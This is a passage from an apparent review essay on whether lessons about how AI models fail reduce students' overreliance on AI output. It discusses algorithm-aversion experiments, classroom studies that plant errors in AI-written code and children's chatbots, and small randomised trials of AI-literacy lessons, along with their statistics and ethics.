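
If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, a student who can't check the outputs should reject the whole group only when more than half are wrong. Here 17 of the 40 are wrong, or 42.5%, so rejecting them all isn't justified. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold drops to 10%, and the student should reject all 40.

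Some checks require much less knowledge than the task itself. Anyone can run a script to see whether it stops with an error, or search for a court case to see whether it exists, but judging whether a real case supports the argument takes legal training. A lesson could therefore help novices with errors that have a simple external check, but do little where the check requires the same understanding as the task.

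Reliance also depends on self-confidence, since people tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, as Lee and See explain. In one study they cite, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a beginner who learns that the model often gets dependencies wrong may keep accepting its designs because she thinks her own would be worse, which may well be true.

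### Keeping the good output

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that seeing errors can backfire. In its first experiment, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

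People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. They also had less confidence in it, about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1 among people who had not seen its forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. People showed the same aversion when predicting airline traffic, though their error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both their own forecasts and the model's had seen the model do better.

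This is a serious warning for failure-mode analysis, but the experiments differ from it in two important ways. Participants made one choice that applied to every forecast in the round, so they couldn't accept the good forecasts and reject the bad ones. The results therefore show a change in general willingness to use the model, but can't show whether people became better or worse at judging individual forecasts. Participants also didn't learn why the model was wrong or when it was likely to be.

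The model also missed most of the time by the experiment's own standard, under which a forecast earned a bonus if it came within five percentiles of the truth. The average bonuses imply that about 18% of the model's forecasts and about 14% of the participants' were that close. A language model that is right on 80% of its outputs would normally make a better impression, but it loses that advantage in a lesson where students see only its flawed output.

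People may keep more of their trust in a machine if they know what is wrong with it. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. By learning to diagnose errors, students could come to expect and work around errors that had seemed erratic. If so, they might even become less likely to underuse the model for the kinds of task it does well.

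Users of a language model can also usually edit its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. A student can rename `data_value_2` and keep the rest of the design. The exercise gives students practice in making such repairs.

Aversion to algorithms isn't universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and they describe the earlier evidence as mixed. People relied more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, but those are matters of taste. Students may therefore begin a course with quite a favourable view of AI, which a lesson could lower considerably. An early loss of trust may also last. In studies that Lee and See review, people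 trusted automation less if it was unreliable at first, even after it improved, and people who stop using a system see less evidence that it works.

Even a small rise in false alarms would matter, because most outputs are right. In the opening example, the learner caught 3 more errors after the lesson. If the learner had also rejected 3 of the 76 right outputs they accepted before it, the number of good decisions would not have changed.

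### Subject knowledge as a rival explanation

To diagnose `elf_workshop` properly, a student has to learn what a transitive dependency is. That knowledge should help them judge any database design, whether it came from a model, a textbook or a classmate. So a lesson on AI failure modes could reduce overreliance without teaching anything lasting about AI, and a good ordinary lesson on normalisation might work just as well.

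The reason for the improvement matters for deciding what to teach and for predicting whether the benefit will extend to other subjects, though it may not matter to a student who only needs to check database designs. If the gain comes from subject knowledge, a course in database design won't help anyone spot an invented quotation in a history essay. But the gain should last when new models are released, because the rules of normalisation stay the same.

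An experiment could separate the two explanations by teaching two randomly chosen groups the same database concepts with the same amount of practice. One group would diagnose typical errors by a language model and learn why it makes them. The other would diagnose typical errors by students, with no mention of AI. Both groups would then judge a new mix of sound and flawed designs, some by the model and some by people. If the lesson works only through subject knowledge, the groups should do about equally well on the model's designs. If it also teaches something about AI, the group that studied AI errors should do better on the model's designs but not on those by people.

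The researchers should also give both groups a database test, in case one lesson taught the subject better. In a further test, students would see only the brief and predict whether the model will get the design right. Knowing the subject can help students anticipate errors a little, because they can tell which tasks are hard for people. It helps much less when the model fails at something people find easy. Success in an unrelated subject would be stronger evidence that students had learned about AI, but failure would prove little, because some error patterns occur in only one subject.

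### What each explanation predicts

A lesson could also work just by making students more cautious, or by getting them to put more effort into checks they already knew how to do. These explanations predict different results on a test that includes both correct and incorrect AI outputs.

| What the lesson changed | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination (d′) | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
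| Knowledge of the model's failure patterns | Falls on the kinds of error in the lesson, if students can check them | Little change, or a fall where students learn that the model is reliable; may rise on sound output that resembles the errors | Rises on the kinds of error in the lesson | Better predictions of where this model will fail |
| Subject knowledge | Falls within the subject | Usually falls within the subject | Rises within the subject | Similar gains in judging people's work |
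| General caution | Falls on most tasks | Rises on most tasks | Stays about the same | More rejection of right output in other subjects too |
| More effort on checking | Falls where students already have the skill to check | Little change, or a fall | Rises where students already have that skill | More time per output; smaller gains under time pressure |

Subject knowledge won't always reduce underreliance. A student who has just learned normalisation may become overconfident and reject a sound design because it differs from her own. Decisions can also get worse while d′ rises. The student who rejected all 40 outputs with implied facts accepted 57 of the 80 right outputs and 3 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.6 but only 74 good decisions. Within those 40 outputs, this student could not tell right from wrong. Researchers therefore need to report d′ for each kind of task, along with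 the number of good decisions.

Timing may help to distinguish caution from knowledge. Lee and See describe experiments in which the effect of a fault on trust was largest at once and then faded exponentially:

loss of trust after time t = initial loss × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time it takes for the loss to shrink to about 37% of its initial size. Those operators ran simulated plants and kept seeing the automation work, so nobody knows what τ would be for students after a lesson. But if students keep using a model that is mostly right, their caution should fade in a similar way, while their knowledge of normalisation should fade more slowly, especially if they keep designing databases. A test on the last day of class could detect both effects, and a second test a few months later would show how much of the change was only caution.

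## Classroom studies in which AI errors are planted on purpose

Teachers who want students to practise on a model's own mistakes may find few to use. In a trial in UK classrooms, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked 3,617 messages to pupils drafted by LearnLM, a Google tutoring model, and flagged factual errors in only five. Similarly, a model that usually solves beginners' programming exercises gives students little reason to read its code. One solution is to plant errors, as Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) did with 917 students in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*.

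### How the bugs got into the code

The students were taking an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland in 2025. They encountered the errors during ordinary work, whereas Hosseini's 13 students had diagnosed flawed designs as a separate exercise. Students had a week for five tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and earned credit for solving two. They described each program in plain English to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the code. They could then run the code on hidden tests to see any failures, and either edit the code or send the model another request.

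Before a student saw any code, the software went through these steps:

1. It ran the model's code on the hidden tests.
2. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug.
3. If the code passed, the software sent it back to the same model with instructions to add a realistic bug, and the model wrote up to five faulty versions.
4. The software tested these versions and gave the student the first one that compiled (meaning the computer could turn it into a working program) but failed the tests.
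5. If no version met both conditions, the student received the original, correct code.

In the counting task, for example, the correct program contains `count++`, which adds 1 for every negative number. One version with a planted error has `count += 2` instead, so a list with three negative numbers gives the answer 6. The program runs without an error message and gives the correct answer for a list with no negative numbers. Changing a single character fixes the error.

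The software put errors into nearly every correct program, including those generated after a second or third request. Students could rarely finish a task by rewording their request, so they usually had to read the code and fix it.

### What students did with planted and natural bugs

Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task. The table shows what students did when the first code they received was faulty.

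| | Planted bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Sent a new request first | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Succeeded immediately, by either route | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Succeeded immediately, among those who edited | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |

The size of an edit is the number of characters a student would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the faulty code into their last version.

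Students seem to have treated planted bugs as small slips in a nearly correct program, and natural bugs more often as a sign that the model had misunderstood the task. The researchers also classified a sample of 204 follow-up requests. After a natural bug in the first reply, the most common kind of request corrected the function's signature (its name and inputs), and the next most common added something missing from the task description. After planted bugs, students more often gave the model hints about how to fix the code. These responses are sensible, because students usually need a better request to fix a wrong signature but not to fix a bug like `count += 2`.

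The table compares different kinds of bugs across different mixes of tasks, so it does not show that planted bugs make students better at debugging. A planted bug starts from a working program, so a small repair always exists, whereas a natural bug may come from a vague request or a task that the model finds hard. In binary addition, the hardest task, 93% of first replies had a natural bug and only 4% a planted one, while in the counting task the figures were 33% and 50%. The pooled percentages therefore partly compare hard tasks with easy ones. When each task is analyzed separately, students were clearly more likely to edit planted bugs than natural ones in two of the five. The difference was not statistically significant in two others, and the binary task had too few planted bugs to tell. The gap in immediate success held in all four tasks with enough data.

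The success rate for new requests also needs careful interpretation. The researchers counted a new request as successful if the model's next program would have passed the tests before the software tampered with it. When the software planted a bug, the model had just solved the task, so a student could succeed by repeating the request without finding the bug. The row for students who edited is better evidence of repair.

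### Repairing a known fault and noticing an unknown one

The researchers warned students at the start that the model was likely to make mistakes, and told them to read its code carefully. The tests then showed them that the code had failed. So students practised finding and fixing a fault they knew was there, but got little practice noticing one that nothing had flagged.

Every student worked with planted bugs, so there was no comparison group, and nobody measured how students relied on AI afterwards. As a next experiment, Pădurean and colleagues suggest planting bugs for only some students and later testing everyone on new problems.

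The lab could also mislead students about the model. GPT-4o-mini's first reply contained correct code in about 50% of sessions, but after errors were planted, students saw correct code in only about 7%. A student who judged the model by the lab would badly underestimate it on these tasks. The planted errors may also be unlike the model's usual ones. The model wrote a doubled counter when asked for a bug, but it may not often make that mistake when asked for correct code. If it doesn't, a student who learns to look for doubled counters has learned a pattern specific to the exercise. Practice in reading code should still help students find mistakes, whoever made them.

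After the lab, students answered a short questionnaire. About 52% agreed that they found it easy to locate and fix bugs, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-written code, with fewer than 6% disagreeing. The researchers also categorized 204 written answers, and the benefits students mentioned most were understanding code and debugging. One student compared the work to training on chess puzzles. Another had decided to try problems alone first and then use only AI code that the student understood.

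That last habit is close to what teachers hope for, but a resolution written at the end of a lab is weak evidence of what the student does the following month. The question was also leading, since it asked what benefits students saw in a task where the model deliberately makes mistakes. One student applied "deliberately" to language models in general, suggesting that they learn to give wrong answers on purpose because wrong answers get users to send another prompt. This was only one student out of hundreds, but planted errors could easily encourage this sort of false theory.

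### Hidden errors in chatbots that children built

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) planted errors without telling the students. The 115 participants were 76 elementary school pupils, 24 children aged 10 to 13 and 15 teenagers aged 14 to 18. In workshops, each participant built one or more chatbots by writing a purpose, a personality and rules, and setting sliders for traits such as how confident the chatbot should sound.

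The software contained a hidden mode for producing hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a model. For each message, a separate model graded the student's written settings for clarity, specificity of the rules, and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to be materially wrong while keeping its style, and it stopped doing so once no grade was low. Students could not turn the mode off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was on.

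The two older groups filled in surveys before and after the workshops. On a five-point scale, average self-rated awareness of hallucinations rose by 0.54 points among the 10- to 13-year-olds and by 0.61 among the teenagers. Students agreed or disagreed with statements about their own abilities, such as being able to identify a made-up answer, so the ratings measured how skilled they felt. The workshops also included direct teaching about hallucinations and had no comparison group. Ozturk and colleagues do not report how many of the planted errors students caught, which would have been much more informative.

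The way the errors were triggered may have misled students about how much clear instructions help. One student described adding a rule to "always double-check information" after the chatbot had started hallucinating a lot, and said that it helped. It may have, and the student saw the model refer to the rule in its displayed reasoning. But the software also stopped planting errors when the rules became more specific, so the student couldn't have told a real improvement in the model from the end of the planted errors. Ozturk and colleagues list clear instructions among the things that students believe make a chatbot trustworthy, and their own software may have contributed to that belief. Better instructions may reduce a real chatbot's errors but don't eliminate them, and a student who expects them to could end up trusting a carefully instructed chatbot too much.

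The study also gives a reason to be careful with questions about trust. Of the 34 chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds built around hobbies, five were meant to give wrong answers and five to talk nonsense. One student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including one designed to be wrong, because both did what they were meant to do. A questionnaire would record this as high trust in a chatbot whose answers the student knew were wrong.

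*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail 76 pupils aged 7 to 9, apparently the elementary group from the same project, who turned their own toys into chatbots. For these pupils, the hidden mode came on just before a lesson about AI mistakes. It changed details of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, such as numbers and names, so the caterpillar might eat five apples instead of three. The children had a copy of the story to check against.

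The researchers searched the chat records for episodes in which a toy visibly failed to do what a child expected, and found 58, from 30 children. In 36 of them, the toy had forgotten something or contradicted its own identity, for example by getting its name wrong. Only seven concerned facts. In all seven, the child corrected the toy or restated the right answer (one told the toy it was lying), and in six the child then tested it again.

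Seven is not a detection rate, because the count leaves out planted errors that children believed and may include errors that were not planted, since the toys ran on a very small model. Only three of the 58 episodes led a child to change the toy's settings, which was the only way a child could stop the planted errors. In the other episodes, the children mostly argued with the toy.

False facts may also be the wrong errors to plant when preparing people for ordinary chatbots. *EduWild* (2026) analysed 900 real conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up, and found that the chatbots failed to follow the teacher's steps and limits more often than they gave incorrect content. Students trained only to check facts would miss failures such as a tutor skipping half the lesson.

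### Students who look for natural errors themselves

Some of the children tested their toys without waiting for a mistake. Xiao and colleagues found that 19 of the 68 children with chat records put a false statement into a question, such as that the caterpillar ate two pears on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, though some of these may have been accidental. This kind of testing doesn't require planted AI errors. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) describes a course at George Mason University in the United States that made it the midterm assignment. The course has no entry requirements and draws more than 80% of its students from outside science and engineering.

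Each team chose a kind of reasoning, such as causal or spatial reasoning, and wrote questions to test it. The team put the questions to several consumer chatbots under the same conditions, then scored separately whether each answer was right and whether its explanation was valid. Teams found right answers with invalid explanations and wrong answers with plausible ones. Team members sometimes disagreed about the scores.

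The double scoring trains students not to be swayed by fluency. Unlike planted errors, the method also shows students what current chatbots actually get right and wrong, and the teacher doesn't have to hide anything. But teams that write questions to make a chatbot fail will see more failures than they would in everyday use, so their results may still underestimate its reliability.

The evidence that the course changed how students judge AI is thin. Of the 38 students enrolled in autumn 2025, 36 handed in the midterm and 33 passed. Shehu reports that students rarely tested AI output or separated fluency from correctness in their first assignment, but did both in a later one, in which they made something with AI. However, Shehu both taught the course and coded the students' work, and the later assignment explicitly asked students to evaluate what they had made. About a fifth of students did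 not submit that assignment. There was no comparison group, and nobody recorded which AI answers students accepted when they weren't being graded on their scepticism.

### A physics partner that might be wrong

*From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to showing what students do with wrong explanations. The AI's errors arose naturally and were not planted. The researchers told 165 students in an introductory university physics course to treat the AI as a fallible peer that could answer up to 40% of the questions incorrectly.

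All the students took a 30-question test of common misconceptions about force and motion, and learned which questions they got wrong. Half of them then discussed those questions with the AI, GPT-4o, while the control group talked with it about the history of physics. Both groups finished with a second test of the same concepts. The researchers excluded students who failed an attention check or rushed the final test, which left 141.

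| | Discussed their mistakes | Discussed physics history |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Second test | 73.2% | 62.7% |

To compare the improvements, physics teachers often use the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

g = (second score − first score) / (100 − first score)

The averages in the table give a g of about 46% for the students who discussed their mistakes and 23% for the others. (The published figures, 47.9% and 27.6%, are slightly higher.) So students learned a good deal of physics from an AI they had been told not to trust fully. But both groups received the same warning, so the trial can't show what effect the warning had, if any. The control group also spent its time on another subject, so part of the gain may come from forty extra minutes on the tested subject. The second test followed immediately, and Weijers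 and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might not last.

Six graduate students in physics then read all 822 conversations about the mistakes. In 11% of them, the AI had explained the key concept inaccurately, and nearly 20% contained at least one definitely false statement. The readers judged that in 6% of conversations, students had accepted the AI's explanation and apparently learned the concept wrongly. If most of these belong to the 11%, students accepted roughly half of the inaccurate explanations despite the warning. In another 8%, students did not accept the explanation, but it is unclear how many of those explanations were accurate, so the students may have shown good judgment or needless doubt.

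On the second test, students did about equally well on the corresponding question whether the AI had explained the concept clearly or wrongly. Weijers and colleagues take this as early evidence that the discussion itself matters more than the AI's accuracy. But the AI's hidden instructions contained the correct answer to each question, so a simpler possibility is that it steered students to the right option even when its explanation was faulty.

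Because those instructions contained the answer, GPT-4o was wrong about the key concept far less often than the 40% in the warning. That figure came from tests in which the model answered the questions by itself and got 59% of them right. The researchers had said "up to" 40%, so the warning wasn't false, but a student who took it as the error rate of the conversation would have been too suspicious. The figure also became outdated quickly, as a newer model, o3, got 83% of the questions right when the researchers tried it after the trial.

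### Whether to tell students

One advantage of keeping planted errors secret is that the teacher can see whether students notice errors when nobody has asked them to look. Students who know that a text contains three planted errors will stop searching once they have found three.

Students may believe the errors a teacher plants. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied how people cope with factual errors from a chatbot while learning science and mathematics online. Li told Stevens News that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they were able to check for errors and were offered a bonus for reporting them. They solved 25–30% of the practice problems where they met errors, while people whose chatbot made no errors solved 60–66% of the same problems. Planted errors that students overlook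 could do the same harm.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, points out that students may be especially vulnerable to errors in class because they expect a teacher's materials to be right. It distinguishes errors that students spot easily from convincing explanations that introduce a wrong concept. A student whom the model wrongly marks down for writing €0.30 instead of 30 cents will probably notice, but a fluent, false account of a statistical idea is much harder to catch. This second kind of error is also more tempting to plant because it gives students better practice.

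The harm a hidden error can do depends mostly on what happens afterwards. In the Auckland lab, the tests exposed every planted bug within minutes, so it seems very unlikely that anyone came away with a false belief about C. The youngest children in the chatbot project had the storybook on their desks and a lesson on AI mistakes straight afterwards. The older students' chatbots are more troubling because they could be about anything. Many were for help with mathematics and four were for health and wellness, where a false answer might matter after the workshop. Parents gave written consent to the research, but all students did the same activities whether or not they took part in it, so parents who refused presumably could not keep their child away from the hidden errors.

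Codes of research ethics generally expect researchers who mislead people to explain the deception afterwards, and a teacher who plants errors outside a study has no obvious reason to do less. Explaining would also improve the lesson. The Auckland software kept a record of each planted bug, so a teacher could show students the model's original program next to the altered one and tell them that the model's first attempt had been right about half the time. This would correct the impression that the model almost never works and give students some sound code to compare with the faulty code. The teacher should also show bugs the model made on its own, so that students don't conclude that AI goes wrong only when somebody tampers with it.

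A general warning, such as the one in Auckland, helps less, and it leaves students to blame the model for errors the teacher told it to make. Constant warnings can also discourage people from using a chatbot. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effect on their learning was mixed, partly because some used the chatbot less.

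Pădurean and colleagues leave to future work the question of how openness about planted bugs affects students' trust and engagement. A reasonable compromise for now is to tell students at the start of term that some AI material will contain planted errors, without saying when, and to reveal each error before the class ends. Students would then know the rules and would not go home believing something false. They would probably also check more carefully than usual all term, so a teacher would need another way to learn how they treat AI output when nobody is testing them.

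## Trials of short lessons on how AI goes wrong

Few of the classroom studies had a comparison group. The trials below all did, but none tested failure-mode analysis by itself. They tested lessons that share parts of it, such as reading about errors, discussing them or encountering them during training.

### Reading about ChatGPT's errors

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested the simplest kind of lesson, a text. In October 2024, final-year students at Estonian high schools read one of two randomly assigned introductions to ChatGPT. The control version described what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The other version began with the same description, then explained that the model predicts the next word, gave advice on writing requests, and described the model's weaknesses with screenshots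 of real mistakes. In one, ChatGPT mistook the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson for a wrestler. Students only had to read the text and were not asked to find or explain any errors.

The students then tried eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for 7th and 8th graders. Below each puzzle was a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer with its working. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and the errors occurred naturally. Students decided whether to use GPT-4o's answer and, if not, chose one of four others.

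| | Control text (17 students) | Text about errors (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Good decisions, out of 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| d′ | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The last two rows are calculated from the averages in the first two. The difference in underreliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the difference in overreliance was not, so the text may have made students' decisions slightly worse. The loss would be larger in ordinary use, where most output is right. With 80 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, the control group's rates would give about 74 good decisions and the other group's about 61, although students might behave differently if they saw fewer errors.

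The content of the text may explain part of this. Students read that ChatGPT's mistakes are unpredictable and that it can fail at even simple mathematics and logic, the subject of every puzzle. Believing both would give a student reason to doubt all eight answers but no way to tell which were wrong. The text's practical tips were to rephrase the question, ask for the reasoning, and check facts elsewhere. These help little with a screenshot of a puzzle answer that already shows its reasoning.

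Some of the errors were visible to anyone who read ChatGPT's working closely. In one puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer. In another, the possible ages of four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working gave one of them an age of 6, and 21 students accepted that answer.

Students who rejected a wrong answer didn't often choose the right one either. Together, the two groups rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct answer 22 times (32%), when guessing among four options would have given 25%. The puzzles were meant for younger students, but many of these students apparently couldn't solve them or didn't try hard enough, and a lesson about AI does little to help with either problem.

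Puppart and Aru link overreliance to fast thinking, because students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.41). But these students also rejected more of the right answers (0.35), which suggests that they were more willing to reject any answer, not that they judged better. The text made no clear difference to decision time, which averaged about a minute and a half per puzzle in both groups.

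Students may also have learned little new from the screenshots. Readers of the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which Puppart and Aru suggest they may already have known about.

### How little a trial of 36 students can exclude

On average, students who read about errors accepted 7 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points fewer to 13 points more, so the text could have halved overreliance or increased it by almost a quarter. The published p-value of .236 is one-sided, while the one for underreliance is two-sided. A two-sided test of overreliance gives about .47.

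A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance only if the true fall is about 28 points. Puppart and Aru would have needed about 260 students in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall of 7 points. They suggest that even a larger trial would probably not find a large effect, but their data don't support much confidence about that.

The result for underreliance is clearer but still imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 33 percentage points. Each student saw only four right answers, so the average difference is about 0.7 of a puzzle per student.

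The researchers excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, which may have enlarged the difference between the groups. This rule removed careless readers from only one group. Careless readers might well accept whatever ChatGPT gives them, so excluding them could give that group less overreliance and more underreliance than it should have. If those five had accepted every answer, for example, including them would have lowered their group's underreliance from 36.8% to 29.2%.

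The small sample also makes the result hard to explain. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text gave students a general aversion to ChatGPT, because an aversion should have reduced overreliance too. But if the text only made students more cautious, and d′ stayed at the control group's 0.7, a fall in their acceptance of right answers to 63% would have come with a fall in their acceptance of wrong ones to about 35%. That is 21 points below the control group, which is within the confidence interval. The result could therefore reflect either general caution or a real loss of ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

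Other short texts seem to have worked better. Puppart and Aru report that Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance with a five-minute text. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Puppart and Aru think people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. The results may also differ because Chiang and Yin's warning told people when to be suspicious, which the Estonian text mostly did not.

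### A workshop with discussion and practice

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a longer and more active lesson with 116 pupils at a French middle school, in the grades for ages 13 to 15. The two-hour workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils discussed common problems in model output as a class, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, and tried it. They then judged the answer and, if needed, rewrote the prompt or continued the conversation.

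Two days later the pupils used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems that had not come up in the workshop. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the prompts left out information that the model needed, and nobody told the pupils this. A control group solved the same problems without attending a workshop.

| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
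|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with information missing | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with information missing | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The first two rows show whether pupils noticed that a prompt lacked something. They don't measure reliance on AI output, because pupils chose the prompt before the model had answered. Average d′, a measure of how well pupils told the two kinds of prompt apart, was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = .150). The workshop group also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts, so part of the change may be that pupils were generally more willing to write their own.

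However, workshop pupils seem to have done better than control pupils when they wrote their own prompts. When control pupils replaced a good prompt, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they kept one. Workshop pupils' answers scored no lower on average when they replaced one. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on signs of a problem more than it helped them detect one.

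Pupils also judged whether the model's answer was correct, which is a closer measure of whether they can tell good output from bad. These judgments depended more on whether the prompt was complete in the workshop group than in the other group (p = .012). This is encouraging, since an incomplete prompt usually leads to a poor answer. But to protect pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, so they could not check whether each answer was correct. The comparison also covers only the prompts that pupils had accepted, and the two groups did not accept the same ones.

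The clearest result is that workshop pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often as the control group. Workshop pupils who asked more follow-up questions also wrote better final answers, which was not true in the control group. Pupils chose when to ask, so more able pupils may have asked more and written better answers anyway.

The evidence for a difference in final scores is weaker. Clerc and colleagues compared the pupils' ranks and found a significant difference (p = .040), but a comparison of the averages gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 2.4 points, which just includes zero.

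### Whole classes and missing pupils

Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random, so whole classes went into one group or the other according to the school timetable. Beforehand, the groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI, but nobody tested their science, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science.

Assigning whole classes also makes the results less certain than the p-values suggest. Classmates share teachers and influence one another, so twenty pupils from one class provide less information than twenty pupils from twenty classes. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

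design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pupils per class, and ρ is the share of the variation between pupils that comes from differences between classes. The analysis treated pupils as independent, which is equivalent to setting ρ at zero. If 20 pupils per class took part and ρ was 0.1, the design effect would be 2.9, and the true standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large as those calculated with ρ at zero. The gap in follow-up questions would then be about 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.8, and the gap in average final scores only about 1. There were probably just a handful of classes, so even a gap of 2.2 standard errors would not be decisive.

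Another 27 pupils, more than a fifth of those who attended the workshop, missed the test because of scheduling at the end of the school year. If they were weaker or less interested than the others, their absence made the workshop look more effective. The control group probably had absentees too, but control pupils had only one session to attend, so any who missed it may never have been counted. The bias is therefore smaller than if only the workshop group had lost pupils, but some probably remains, because workshop pupils had to attend twice to be included.

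The researchers also excluded 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems. This could have affected the results if asking more questions slowed some workshop pupils down.

Even if the workshop caused all the differences, we can't attribute them to the discussion of faulty output. That was one of several activities, and the largest change was in continuing a conversation after a poor answer, which pupils had practised directly. A workshop on prompts alone might have worked as well. The control pupils had no alternative lesson, so some of the effect might come from spending two hours with researchers who clearly wanted pupils to question the AI.

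### Being told of failures and experiencing them

The Estonian students read about errors that had happened to someone else. An older experiment on automation compared this kind of knowledge with first-hand experience. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes 24 engineering students running a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to see readings such as tank levels, which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two side tasks to keep them busy.

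The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students then trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew what they had missed. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also been watching the system more closely while everything seemed to be in order, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the first group.

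Three faults later, the aid missed another one. 22% of the first group overlooked it, about the same as the 18% in the second group. The first group had apparently learned as much from a single failure during the test as the second group had from the training. Training lets people learn from a first failure that does no harm, unlike a student who discovers invented sources only after handing in an essay.

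Training with missed alarms did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. At the last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but named the wrong cause, and about 74% of all the students followed its advice, with hardly any difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched the system no more closely when no alarm had sounded.

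Bahner and colleagues see this as a good sign, because it means people can distrust one function of a machine without distrusting all of it. It also means that such training has to include each kind of failure. The same may hold for language models. A requirement missing from a database design resembles a missed alarm, and practice on broken links, which are more like false diagnoses, might not prepare students to notice the missing requirement.

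Checking also didn't always help. About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to recognize that it was wrong. They either misread the evidence or gave more weight to the aid's diagnosis.

These results come from only 23 students (the researchers excluded one), or about ten per group. The gap at the first missed alarm is probably not due to chance, but the sample is too small to estimate its size precisely. Bahner and colleagues do not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so the experiment provides no evidence about underreliance.

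Experiencing a failure also differs from diagnosing one in class. The trainees had to notice, while busy with other things, that an alarm had not sounded. In a failure-mode exercise, students already know there is an error, as they did in the Auckland lab once the tests had failed. If people learn from experience because they have to notice the failure themselves, an exercise that removes that need may lose much of the benefit.

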